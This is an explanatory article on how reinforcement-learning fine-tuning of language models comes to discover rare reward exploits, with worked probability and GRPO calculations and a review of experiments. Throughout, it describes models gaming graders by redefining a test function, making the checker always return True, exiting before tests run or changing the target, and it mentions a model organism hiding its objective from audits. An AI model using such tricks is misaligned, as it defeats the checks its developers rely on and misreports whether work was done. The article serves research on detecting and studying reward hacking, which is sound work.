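# How curricula, reward shaping and exploration bonuses make rare reward exploits discoverable

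## Why a profitable exploit can go unlearned

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that scored well more likely. The system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Reinforcement learning is decades older than today's language models, but since 2022 developers have used it at scale as a late stage in training them, after the models have learned to predict text.

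In that setting the policy is the language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one, and an episode as a full response. The reward is usually a single number given at the end of the response, such as 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The model produces many complete responses, called rollouts, for each prompt, and they differ because it draws tokens at random from a probability distribution. Most of the search for better behaviour comes from that randomness.

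The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a set of small experiments by an AI company, contrasts the intent, which people can describe in words, with the training signal, which is simpler because it has to be measurable. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is a separate measure of whether the intended task got done. A reward exploit, or hack, is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. Yang and colleagues retell a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game, rewarded for collecting items along the course, learned to circle one small area and collect the same items repeatedly without finishing the race.

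The boat's scoring rule was at fault. In other cases the rule is sensible but the environment has a flaw, such as a bug that lets the agent skip the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates the two kinds because they need different fixes, though it acknowledges that the distinction isn't always clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward function hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward, a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues that covers both kinds. By that standard most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, which is why the book advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward.

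Training may still never find an exploit, because the algorithm can strengthen only behaviour that occurs in rollouts. The discoverability gap arises when an exploit would earn a high reward but occurs so rarely that the run ends before the algorithm has any instance of it to reinforce.

### Why anyone would want the exploit found

A developer shipping a product is lucky if its model never discovers an exploit, but researchers who study reward hacking need models that do. They use some of these as model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that it can be studied. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one on its Alignment Science blog that was trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a second model that scores responses). The trained model concealed its objective from automated red-teaming, and simple black-box auditing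 methods failed to uncover it. This result is useful because the researchers knew the objective beforehand and could tell that the audits had missed it. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the audit may have been poor or there may have been nothing to find.

Testing a detector requires the same kind of known answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that when a language model judges responses, nobody can observe their true quality or say when hacking began. They therefore combined two judges. The first scores the response normally, and the second adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever it detects one chosen quirk, such as praise for the response itself. Tracking the two scores separately let the researchers find the training step at which the proxy diverges from the clean score. They used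 those steps to grade an automated agent that looks for hacking in training logs.

A third use is the stress test, in which a developer runs a model in a training environment to find the environment's weaknesses. One of the experimental prompts in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tells the model to hack at every opportunity because doing so will help the developers understand their environments.

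In all these projects, a run without hacking is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B in eight settings, each with its own planted quirk and task set. In two of them no hacking emerged, although the bonus was available throughout. They suspect the behaviours were too rare in those domains for the model to find. If a stress test also produced no hacking, the environment could be sound or the search could have stopped too soon.

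### The odds of a first hit

How long a search needs to be is a matter of simple probability. Let p be the chance that a single rollout contains the exploit. Before training starts, p is the exploit's baseline frequency. If rollouts are independent, the chance that N of them all miss is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A training step with 32 prompts and 16 rollouts on each produces 512 rollouts. This is a realistic batch size, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, reports the same numbers. If p, the chance that a rollout finds the exploit, is 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one rollout in a step finds it is 1 − 0.9999^512, or about 5%. The first discovery therefore comes after about 20 steps on average, but the wait varies widely. About half of all such runs would find the exploit by step 14, and nearly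 one in twenty would still not have found it after 60 steps.

That wait becomes unmanageable when the exploit takes several moves. Suppose a model must locate the file with the expected outputs, read it, and then write code that returns those outputs, and each move independently has a 1% chance. The whole sequence then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. The chance of a hit per training step drops to about 0.05%, and the first hit takes about 1,950 steps on average. A run of 200 steps would have roughly a 10% chance of containing even one. Because a partial exploit earns nothing, the many rollouts that make only the first move provide no reward to learn from, which is why such an exploit is trained in stages. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about honest reasoning, where the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the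 chain.

Whether an exploit is too rare to learn depends on the training budget as well as the exploit. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement alone, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. If p stayed constant, the 1-in-10,000 exploit would be expected to appear about 530 times in a run of that size, and the 1-in-a-million exploit about five times. An academic group with a few hundred steps can fail to find an exploit that would appear in a large developer's run.

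The weakest assumption in the calculation is that p stays constant. Training on honest solutions changes what the model tends to produce, and can make the exploit more or less likely long before the first hit. *SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast the onset of hacking, meaning the step at which hacking reaches a stated share of rollouts, usually half. It concludes that the initial hacking rate alone does not reliably predict onset. The calculation also assumes that the moves are independent, which is doubtful. A model that has already opened the file of expected outputs is probably much more likely than usual to use them. If so, multiplying three separate rates would understate p.

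Direct measurements of p are scarce because they are expensive. In one experiment, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, sampled around 10,000 attempts at exploitable coding problems from GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at the very start of a fine-tuning run and found two exploits. Four of the exploit types did not appear until much later in the run. Those four covered 62 problems with 64 attempts each, or about 4,000 attempts, and a true rate as high as 1 in 1,300 would still produce no exploits in that many attempts about 5% of the time. The run used supervised training on examples of other exploits, so it shows how rare an untaught exploit can be, but not how fast reinforcement would spread one. EleutherAI was partly interested in the reverse inference, that a developer who could show that the hack rate is tiny compared with the number of completions in a run could conclude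 that the run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. Two exploits in 10,000 attempts fall far short of supporting that conclusion for a run with millions of completions.

In the same experiment, EleutherAI searched the models' written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits had no such word in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later one. The first exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in exploitative code. If that holds for reinforcement learning, p should include accidents, and an estimate based only on deliberate attempts would be too low.

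### What a single success teaches

A hit matters only through what the algorithm then does with it. The usual algorithm in this literature is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older method that uses less memory. GRPO compares each rollout with the other rollouts on the same prompt. For rollout i with reward r_i, the group-relative advantage is

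A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes tokens more likely if their rollout has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends on how a completion compares with others for the same prompt rather than with an absolute standard, which is why GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than other methods.

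Consider a prompt too hard for the model to solve honestly. Sixteen rollouts come back, fifteen fail with reward 0, and one contains the exploit and gets reward 1. The mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is 0.242. The lone success has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 = +3.87, and each failure has (0 − 0.0625)/0.242 = −0.26. (These values depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes of group-relative estimates in general. Dividing by 15 instead of 16 inside the formula gives +3.75 and −0.25.)

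A rare success is strongly reinforcing once it occurs. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt is the average difference between the successful and the failed rollouts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. With k successes among G rollouts, that multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G. It peaks at 0.5 for an even split, and a single success in sixteen already gives 0.242, nearly half the maximum. But the exploit's contribution comes from only one of the 32 prompts in the batch, and the others update the same model weights.

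If all sixteen rollouts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick call a group silent when its rollouts all fail or all succeed. This happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a rollout succeeds and G is the group size. If the only way to earn reward on a prompt is an exploit that appears in 1 in 10,000 rollouts, 99.8% of groups of sixteen are silent. Silent groups are also common in ordinary training. Using measured solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight are silent.

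Some training systems discard silent groups, in which every answer succeeds or every answer fails. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system, keeps sampling prompts until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. This keeps silent groups out of the average but does not make the exploit more frequent. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, this mostly discards hard prompts. An alternative is to keep drawing answers to the same prompt until both a success and a failure have appeared. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of draws as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is about ten draws at a success rate of 10%, and 10,000 at 1 in 10,000, which is the same wait as in the previous calculation but with every draw on a single prompt.

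Success can silence a group just as failure can. Suppose the prompt is easy, fifteen honest attempts pass, and the sixteenth rollout passes by the exploit. All sixteen rewards are 1 and all sixteen advantages are 0. The exploit appeared, it worked, and the algorithm learned nothing from it. Between the two extremes, its advantage shrinks as honest success becomes more common:

| Honest attempts that pass, out of 15 | Advantage of the exploit (and of each honest pass) | Advantage of each failure |
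|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 11 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 14 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 15 | 0 | no failures |

In the middle rows, the exploit still gains an advantage over failed attempts but none over honest solutions, which get the same credit per rollout and are far more common. With seven honest passes in the group, the update reinforces seven honest solutions for each exploit.

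The tie depends on the exploit and the honest solution earning the same reward. If the exploit earns more, it stands out even when every other rollout succeeds honestly. Suppose fifteen honest rollouts score 1.0 and one hacked rollout scores 1.5. The hacked rollout again has an advantage of +3.87, and it would have the same advantage at 1.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Prime Intellect's experiments have this structure, with a hidden bonus for a particular word added to a visible score for following instructions. Hacking takes over once the visible score is saturated, because only the bonus still differs between rollouts. In a coding task graded only pass or fail, saturation has the opposite effect, because a hacked pass earns the same reward as an honest one. Claims that easy tasks encourage or discourage hacking are therefore hard to interpret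 without knowing which reward structure the experiment used.

### Three causes of the gap

Prime Intellect lists three conditions for a model to learn a hack: the hack's reward has to vary among the rollouts being compared, the model needs a nonzero chance of producing the hack, and the reward for the visible task must not dominate the update. The second condition covers two situations that a researcher would want to distinguish because their remedies differ.

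In the first case, the model cannot produce the exploit even when a prompt asks for it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with checking programs that are vulnerable to those exploits. Qwen 3 4B failed to find many of the types even when told to look for them. Two larger models showed some ability to find one type, replacing functionality with a mock version, but only after fine-tuning on examples of other exploits. More rollouts are a poor remedy because p may be effectively zero.

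A model can also be capable of finding an exploit and not try it. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that this difference is connected to its earlier failure to get Qwen models to hack much through reinforcement learning.

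The null results of Wang and colleagues probably belong here too. One of the planted quirks that never caught on was a bonus for phrases of blessing in an instruction-following task. Qwen3-4B could produce such phrases, and did so in 98.67% of trials when the researchers asked for them. On their reading, it failed to learn the exploit because it never produced one unasked. Another possible explanation is that blessings lowered the response's score from the clean judge. In the six settings where hacking did emerge, it emerged later when the quirk tended not to occur alongside good work. That fits either explanation, and the published results do not settle which is right.

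Finally, the model may try the exploit and gain nothing, because honest solutions to the same prompt earn just as much reward. Here p can be quite high, and a researcher who counts exploits in the rollouts will see them, perhaps for hundreds of steps, without their becoming more frequent. The researcher can recognise this case by checking the advantages of the rollouts that contain the exploit, which will be near zero or no higher than those of the honest passes. To tell the other two causes apart, the researcher can ask the model outright for the exploit and compare how often it succeeds with its unprompted rate.

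Supervised training on worked examples teaches the model how to carry out an exploit, though it usually makes the model readier to use it as well. Prompts affect whether the model tries the exploit, and so do training documents about reward hacking, which Anthropic found could increase or decrease the behaviour depending on their content. Exploration bonuses also encourage the model to try it, by rewarding outputs that are new to the learner. A curriculum of easier exploits can build both knowledge and readiness, one step at a time. Shaping rewards give credit for each step, so that half an exploit earns something, and they can raise the exploit's reward above that of honest work when the two would otherwise tie. Choosing harder tasks helps only with the tie, by removing honest successes that earned the same reward, and leaves the exploit as rare as before.

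## How rare an exploit can be and still be learned

Several experiments have tested whether a model can find an exploit through ordinary training alone, and their results seem to conflict. Prime Intellect found that a small model learned an exploit it initially produced in roughly 1 in 640 responses, and concluded that no exploit is too rare for reinforcement learning to amplify. EleutherAI's models learned hardly any of the 26 kinds of exploit available to them. Differences in how many rewarded examples of the exploit would be expected in each run explain much of the conflict.

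### A planted keyword

Prime Intellect ran the cheapest of these tests. It trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model so small that a run took 30 minutes and cost $0.64, on short writing tasks with a hidden reward for using one word, which was "silver" in most of the experiments. A typical prompt asks for a short response about the benefits of exercise, in exactly five sentences, all in lower case and without commas. A program checks these requirements and computes the visible reward. A separate check sets the hidden reward to 1 if the response contains "silver" and 0 if it doesn't. The word doesn't appear in the prompt and has nothing to do with the task, so it is clear whether a given response contains the hack.

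The training reward mixes the two scores:

combined = (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden,

where w is the weight on the hidden reward. Adding the keyword pays whenever it costs less than w/(1 − w) of visible score. Take w = 0.2 and a task with nine checks, with the average of the checks as the visible reward. The threshold is then 0.25, so a response with the keyword beats one without it even if it fails two more checks (a loss of 0.22), but not if it fails three.

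To study rarity, the company dropped the checks and asked only for a story about an ancient forest. It picked six words by trial and error, ranging from ones that suit such a story to ones that don't, and ran a separate experiment with each as the only hidden keyword. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

| Keyword | Baseline frequency | Matching count out of 640 | Expected uses per batch of 128 at the start | Steps until half of responses contain it |
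|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | 0.2 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 107 | 0 |

The counts in the third column are inferred from the percentages, all six of which match whole numbers of responses out of 640, or five batches of 128. If the sample was 640 responses, the model used "Tuesday" once before training, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times, and these counts are too small to rank the words. A word that appears once in 640 responses could have a true rate from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115 (the 95% confidence interval).

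Prime Intellect reports that above a baseline of about 1%, each doubling of the baseline saves three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below that level. The table roughly fits the first claim but not the second. For rare words, the wait grows much faster than the rule for common words implies. Going from "midnight" to "Tuesday" cuts the baseline tenfold, or by 3.3 halvings, which at five steps each would add about 17 steps, but it added more than 80.

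Part of the reason may be that "Tuesday" doesn't belong in the story. "Copper" fits easily, as in a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and training on it barely changed the rest of the vocabulary. Training on "Tuesday" moved nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The company interpreted this as the model writing an adventure rather than a fairy tale, so that a weekday could plausibly occur. A rare word may therefore also require many other changes, and the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of needing those changes.

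In the "silver" runs, the share of responses containing the keyword stays near zero for a while, then climbs to about half within roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaks within two steps of the halfway point, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5. The flat start matters more in practice, because a researcher who stopped the run during it would report that the model had not learned the exploit.

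### Competition from the visible task

Prime Intellect attributes the timing of these takeoffs to competing gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the model's weights. Each response adds very little information to it, essentially whether that response did better or worse than the others in its group. If the responses differ a lot on the visible task, those differences largely determine which ones count as better, and the keyword has little influence. If they all do equally well or equally badly on that task, only the keyword separates them.

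The GRPO formula indicates the size of the effect. Suppose one of sixteen responses contains the keyword and w = 0.2. If all sixteen have the same visible score, the response with the keyword has an advantage of +3.87, like any lone success. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the response with the keyword has an average visible score, its advantage is only +1.12. The keyword adds as much reward as before, but GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation. In a trainer that skips this division, the visible task would hinder learning of the exploit mainly by adding noise.

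To test the account, the company kept the prompts and the keyword the same and changed only how it computed the visible reward.

| Visible reward | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contain the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Response must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
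| Average of all checks | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The order fits the explanation, since the two slowest runs are the ones in which the visible score could improve gradually. Still, the keyword reached half of responses in all five runs, and the best choice of difficulty delayed this by 39 steps compared with the worst. The smaller gaps may be noise, because Prime Intellect gives only one figure per setting. In a separate experiment on prompts, a 1B run with no system message reached the halfway point at step 64. If that run had the same settings as the 58-step one, which seems likely, chance alone can shift the result by six steps.

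Two measures that should have discouraged the keyword encouraged it instead. One was an extra check against any word containing the letter "v", which rules out "silver". Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the check limited how high the visible score could go, and once that score stopped rising, the keyword spread anyway. The other was an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours. It brought the halfway point forward from step 64 to step 41 for the 1B model, and from step 66 to step 53 for a 3B model. The company suspects that naming metals made related words more likely, and that models this small handle "do not" poorly. If so, the instruction raised the baseline frequency of the exploit. With an instruction that permitted the model to optimise for any scoring pattern, the 1B model reached the halfway point at step 51, sooner than with no instruction, but the keyword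 did not take off in the 3B model within 100 steps.

### Whether there is a floor

Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity floor, meaning no baseline frequency low enough to make a hack safe. Taken literally, this is close to a truism, because an exploit with any nonzero probability will appear eventually, and the algorithm will reinforce it if it earns more than the responses around it. A developer needs to know whether that will happen before the run ends, and the keyword experiments provide little evidence on this. The lowest baseline rate tried was 0.16%, and that keyword appeared in 47.7% of responses when training stopped, clearly on course to reach half.

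The conditions also favoured the exploit. With the checks removed, the keyword seems to have had little to compete against in the forest story, and the company says hacking is easiest in that situation. The exploit also took only one step, using a word. Three independent steps, each as rare as using "Tuesday", would occur together only once in about 262 million responses.

A more demanding test comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a second language model as the judge. Such judges have odd weaknesses. Some will accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each pattern of this kind, the researchers calculate an exposure:

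exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), p is the share of responses that consist of the pattern, and a is the judge's acceptance rate for it. Exposure is thus the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start of training.

Before training, the model almost never produced these patterns. Of 174,760 sampled responses, 19 fell into any of the 14 families that Lyu and colleagues tracked, about 1 in 9,200. Even if the judge accepted every such response, exposure would be below 0.03, and no exploit took off within 300 steps in the runs without added examples. Exploits took off only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples so that it produced the patterns more often. In the 36 main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. Among those that did, the onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional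 to exposure.

The inverse proportion between exposure and waiting time suggests that the apparent minimum exposure of 1.92 depends on the length of the run. Each successful pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its onset. If takeoff requires a few hundred rewarded examples, 1.92 is roughly the lowest exposure that can supply them in 300 steps. The unaided model's exposure was about 70 times lower, so the same proportion predicts a wait of about 20,000 steps. That is about five million responses, roughly the number that DeepSeek sampled to train R1-Zero. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. It also treats all 14 families as one exploit and assumes that the judge accepts every instance, so the wait for any single pattern would be longer.

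By the same measure, the "Tuesday" run had an exposure of about 0.2, and its exploit rate rose sharply far sooner than these results would predict. The most obvious reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. Prime Intellect used 10⁻⁴, and Lyu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶. *SimHack* confirms that the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of rollouts per prompt all affect how soon the exploit rate rises. The models and tasks also differed, so developers can't apply a threshold from either result to another run.

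Models can also fail to learn an exploit for reasons other than rarity. Lyu and colleagues found that on easy problems, models did not learn some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. The vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to those problems, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems. In the keyword experiments, by contrast, easy tasks sped up hacking because the exploit earned a bonus on top of a perfect visible score.

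To be learned, a pattern also has to earn more reward than the average response. In one run, the judge accepted responses that imitated a system message on 30% of problems, only slightly more than the 26% acceptance rate for all the model's responses. The imitation did not become more frequent, even though, based on exposure, it was the pattern most likely to be learned.

Starting rates are less useful for predicting what happens after the first exploit takes hold. Lyu and colleagues ran six further experiments with two planted patterns, one more frequent and the other more acceptable to the judge. The pattern with the higher exposure took off first every time. In four experiments, that was the more frequent pattern. In three of those four, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced it by the end, despite a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first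 exploit filled most of each group, its acceptance rate became the group average, so only a pattern with a higher rate could gain. *SimHack* describes a similar change in a coding environment where the model can see a few example tests. At first, most of the code that passed only those tests was simply wrong and openly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers eventually dominated.

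### Exploits in code

A model has more ways to cheat when a test program checks its code than when a judge grades its answer, and several groups have seen models find one without help. Wong, Engels and Nanda built an environment from medium and hard problems on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. In the prompt, they tell the model, Qwen3-4B, that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but not that it can define run_tests() itself, in which case the grader runs the model's version.

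Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in this way in 0.09% of responses. Training used 16 responses per prompt and 256 responses per step. In every run the researchers observed, the model discovered the loophole, and hacks outnumbered correct solutions within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the trained models hacked on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still redefined the function.

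At a rate of 0.09%, batches of 256 contain an attempt about once every four or five steps, so the exposure is at most 0.23. That is close to the figure for "Tuesday", and the wait was similar, with a learning rate (7 × 10⁻⁵) not far below the one in the keyword runs. The match gives some support to the idea of counting rewarded examples, but the 0.09% may rest on a single response. The test set had 113 problems, and the researchers sampled each one ten times. If they measured the initial rate that way, one attempt in 1,130 responses would round to 0.09%.

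Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report a slower case in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems using a test program with three flaws, which they did not tell the model about. A submission could exploit these by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting before the tests had run, or adding a configuration file that changed how the tests worked. Sustained hacking, defined as at least 25% of responses at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. The rate later approached 65%.

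In both environments, one trick works on almost every problem. But in EleutherAI's testbed, djinn, each of the 26 exploit types has its own vulnerable checker, so a trick that passes one problem usually fails on the next. Some of the exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder types, the checker calculates the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives the submitted code, so the code can change the inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

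EleutherAI mainly trained the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. It varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs gave the models feedback and a second attempt. Hacking grew very slowly if at all, unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits. In its published example run, the difference between the vulnerable checker's reward and a secure checker's reward rose about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. This difference overstates the amount of hacking because it also includes honest but faulty code that passed weak tests.

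Qwen 3 models can learn an exploit through reinforcement learning, as the 4B version did on the LeetCode problems, so a more likely explanation is that each exploit works on only a small share of the problems. If the 26 types were equally common, an exploit that the model tried on 0.16% of the problems where it works would earn reward in about 0.006% of all responses. With a batch of 128 responses, the exploit would succeed once every 127 steps on average.

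A model could make up for this if success with one exploit made it more likely to try others. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 lacks this tendency, and its fine-tuning comparison is consistent with that. After training on some exploit types, Qwen 3 32B seldom used unfamiliar ones unless told to look for them, whereas GPT-OSS 20B often used them without being told to. Competition is another possible explanation, because overall reward was rising much faster than hacking in the example run, and Prime Intellect found that hacking came latest under that condition. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

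### Estimating a rate too low to observe

A developer who wants to know a rare exploit's rate before training must sample many responses. If N independent responses contain no exploit, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/N. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would therefore take about three million responses with no exploit, as many as a long training run generates.

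In a second study, EleutherAI tried a shortcut called importance sampling. The general idea is to draw samples in a way that makes the rare event common, and then to correct for the distortion. The researchers supply the first few words of the model's reasoning, chosen to lead toward an exploit, and let the model complete the response. They count the exploits that result, but each one counts for less if the model was unlikely to begin that way unprompted. For a set of problems T, the estimated rate is

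p̂ = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/mₜ) Σᵢ Eᵢ × P(yᵢ | t) / Q(yᵢ | t).

Here mₜ is the number of attempts at problem t, and yᵢ is the opening supplied in attempt i. Eᵢ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. P is the probability that the model would write that opening, and Q is the probability that the source that supplied it would. If the source writes an opening 10% of the time and the model would write it once in 100,000 responses, each exploit that follows it counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

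The method needs openings that lead to exploits and that the model might plausibly have written. To get them, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model, GPT-OSS-20b, on exploitative solutions with the reasoning left out, then let the copy reason before it answered. The copy's reasoning drifted toward exploits but still resembled the original model's. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the copy led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to exploits in 3.8%, but were typically trillions of times less probable under the original model. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 led to exploits in only 0.5%.

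The researchers trained a model to exploit and compared the estimates with direct counts at successive checkpoints. They used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because it let them run many more experiments.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
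| 25 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻² |
| 44 | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻² |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates are two to five orders of magnitude too low. They come close to the true rate only once exploits are common enough to count. The last two estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability and indicates how noisy the method is. The early errors are dangerous because they understate the risk. A developer who trusted the first estimate would expect 3 exploits in a billion responses, when the true rate was nearly 3 in ten thousand.

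The estimates fail early in training because they wrongly assume that a model usually reasons about exploiting a problem before doing so. EleutherAI searched the reasoning for words such as "cheat" and found that most early exploits were apparently accidents. At checkpoint 44, the reasoning behind most exploits did contain such a word, but it typically first appeared 41% of the way through. The supplied openings steer the model toward an exploit from the first words, so they do not capture how most early exploits occurred.

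The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which exploit types would later exceed a rate of 10%, and the slope of the estimates ranked every type that did above every type that didn't. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that did not exceed 10% came from models trained on unrelated data. As the researchers acknowledge, the test therefore mostly showed that the slope could distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

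Beigi and colleagues got an early warning of hacking by showing the model finished solutions and asking whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and, if a wrong solution would pass, why. By about step 103, the model was regularly identifying a working exploit, some 60 steps before sustained hacking began. This can still fit the finding that early exploits are accidental, because the two groups measured different things. A model may recognise a flaw in a solution it is shown well before it mentions one in its own reasoning. Nearly a third of the exploit mechanisms the model described when asked directly were missing from its written reasoning, so a search for telltale words would undercount them. The change in the model's judgements also fits the accidental account. In its reasoning, it defended 82% of a fixed set of exploits as correct solutions at step 40, but only 14%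 at step 200.

For known exploits and short runs, plain sampling may be enough. Lyu and colleagues found every pattern capable of winning by drawing 4,000 responses from each starting model, about 5% of what a training run uses. In all 12 main runs where any pattern took off, the one with the highest exposure did so first. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first one in 6 of those runs. But the winning patterns were relatively common, with about two or more rewarded examples per step. An exploit at 0.09%, the initial rate on the LeetCode problems, would appear three or four times in 4,000 responses. One at 0.01% would have a two-in-three chance of not appearing at all. Sampling also requires a detector for each exploit, and as EleutherAI points out, someone who knows the exact rate of one class of hacks can still miss a more probable class.

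## Teaching the exploit before reinforcement learning

When an exploit is too rare for a training run to find, a researcher can raise its starting rate before the run begins, which is called a warm start. Lyu and colleagues did this with odd answer patterns, and no exploit became common in their runs without it. The researcher can fine-tune the model on worked examples of the exploit, train it on documents that describe the exploit, or describe the exploit in the prompt. Each method adds some mixture of knowledge (the model can carry out the exploit) and willingness (it tries the exploit unasked). Each also changes the model in other ways, which matters if the aim is to study how models start to hack.

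### Worked examples

The clearest experiment with worked examples began with a teacher model that cheated without being asked. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a coding task around the arithmetic game Countdown, in which a player must reach a target by combining several numbers, using each exactly once. In one of their problems the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. (One answer is 83 − 10 − 96 ÷ 6.)

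The model receives two files and returns edited versions of both. The first, solution.py, contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression. The second, test.py, contains the function that checks the answer. The honest solution is to fill in the blank and change nothing else. The model can also cheat by rewriting the checking function to always return True or by changing the target to a number it has reached.

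The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution. The true reward, which the researchers keep out of training, is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. Because checking the true answer takes only arithmetic, the researchers can count hacks exactly, which is rare in this literature.

Khalifa and colleagues first ran GRPO on eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with no preparation. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game.

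For the warm start, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, which is a common way to clean such data. They fine-tuned the smaller models on these solutions for five passes, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. In about 1.2% of the solutions, or roughly 190, o4-mini had failed to solve the problem and tampered with the checking function instead, which let them pass the filter.

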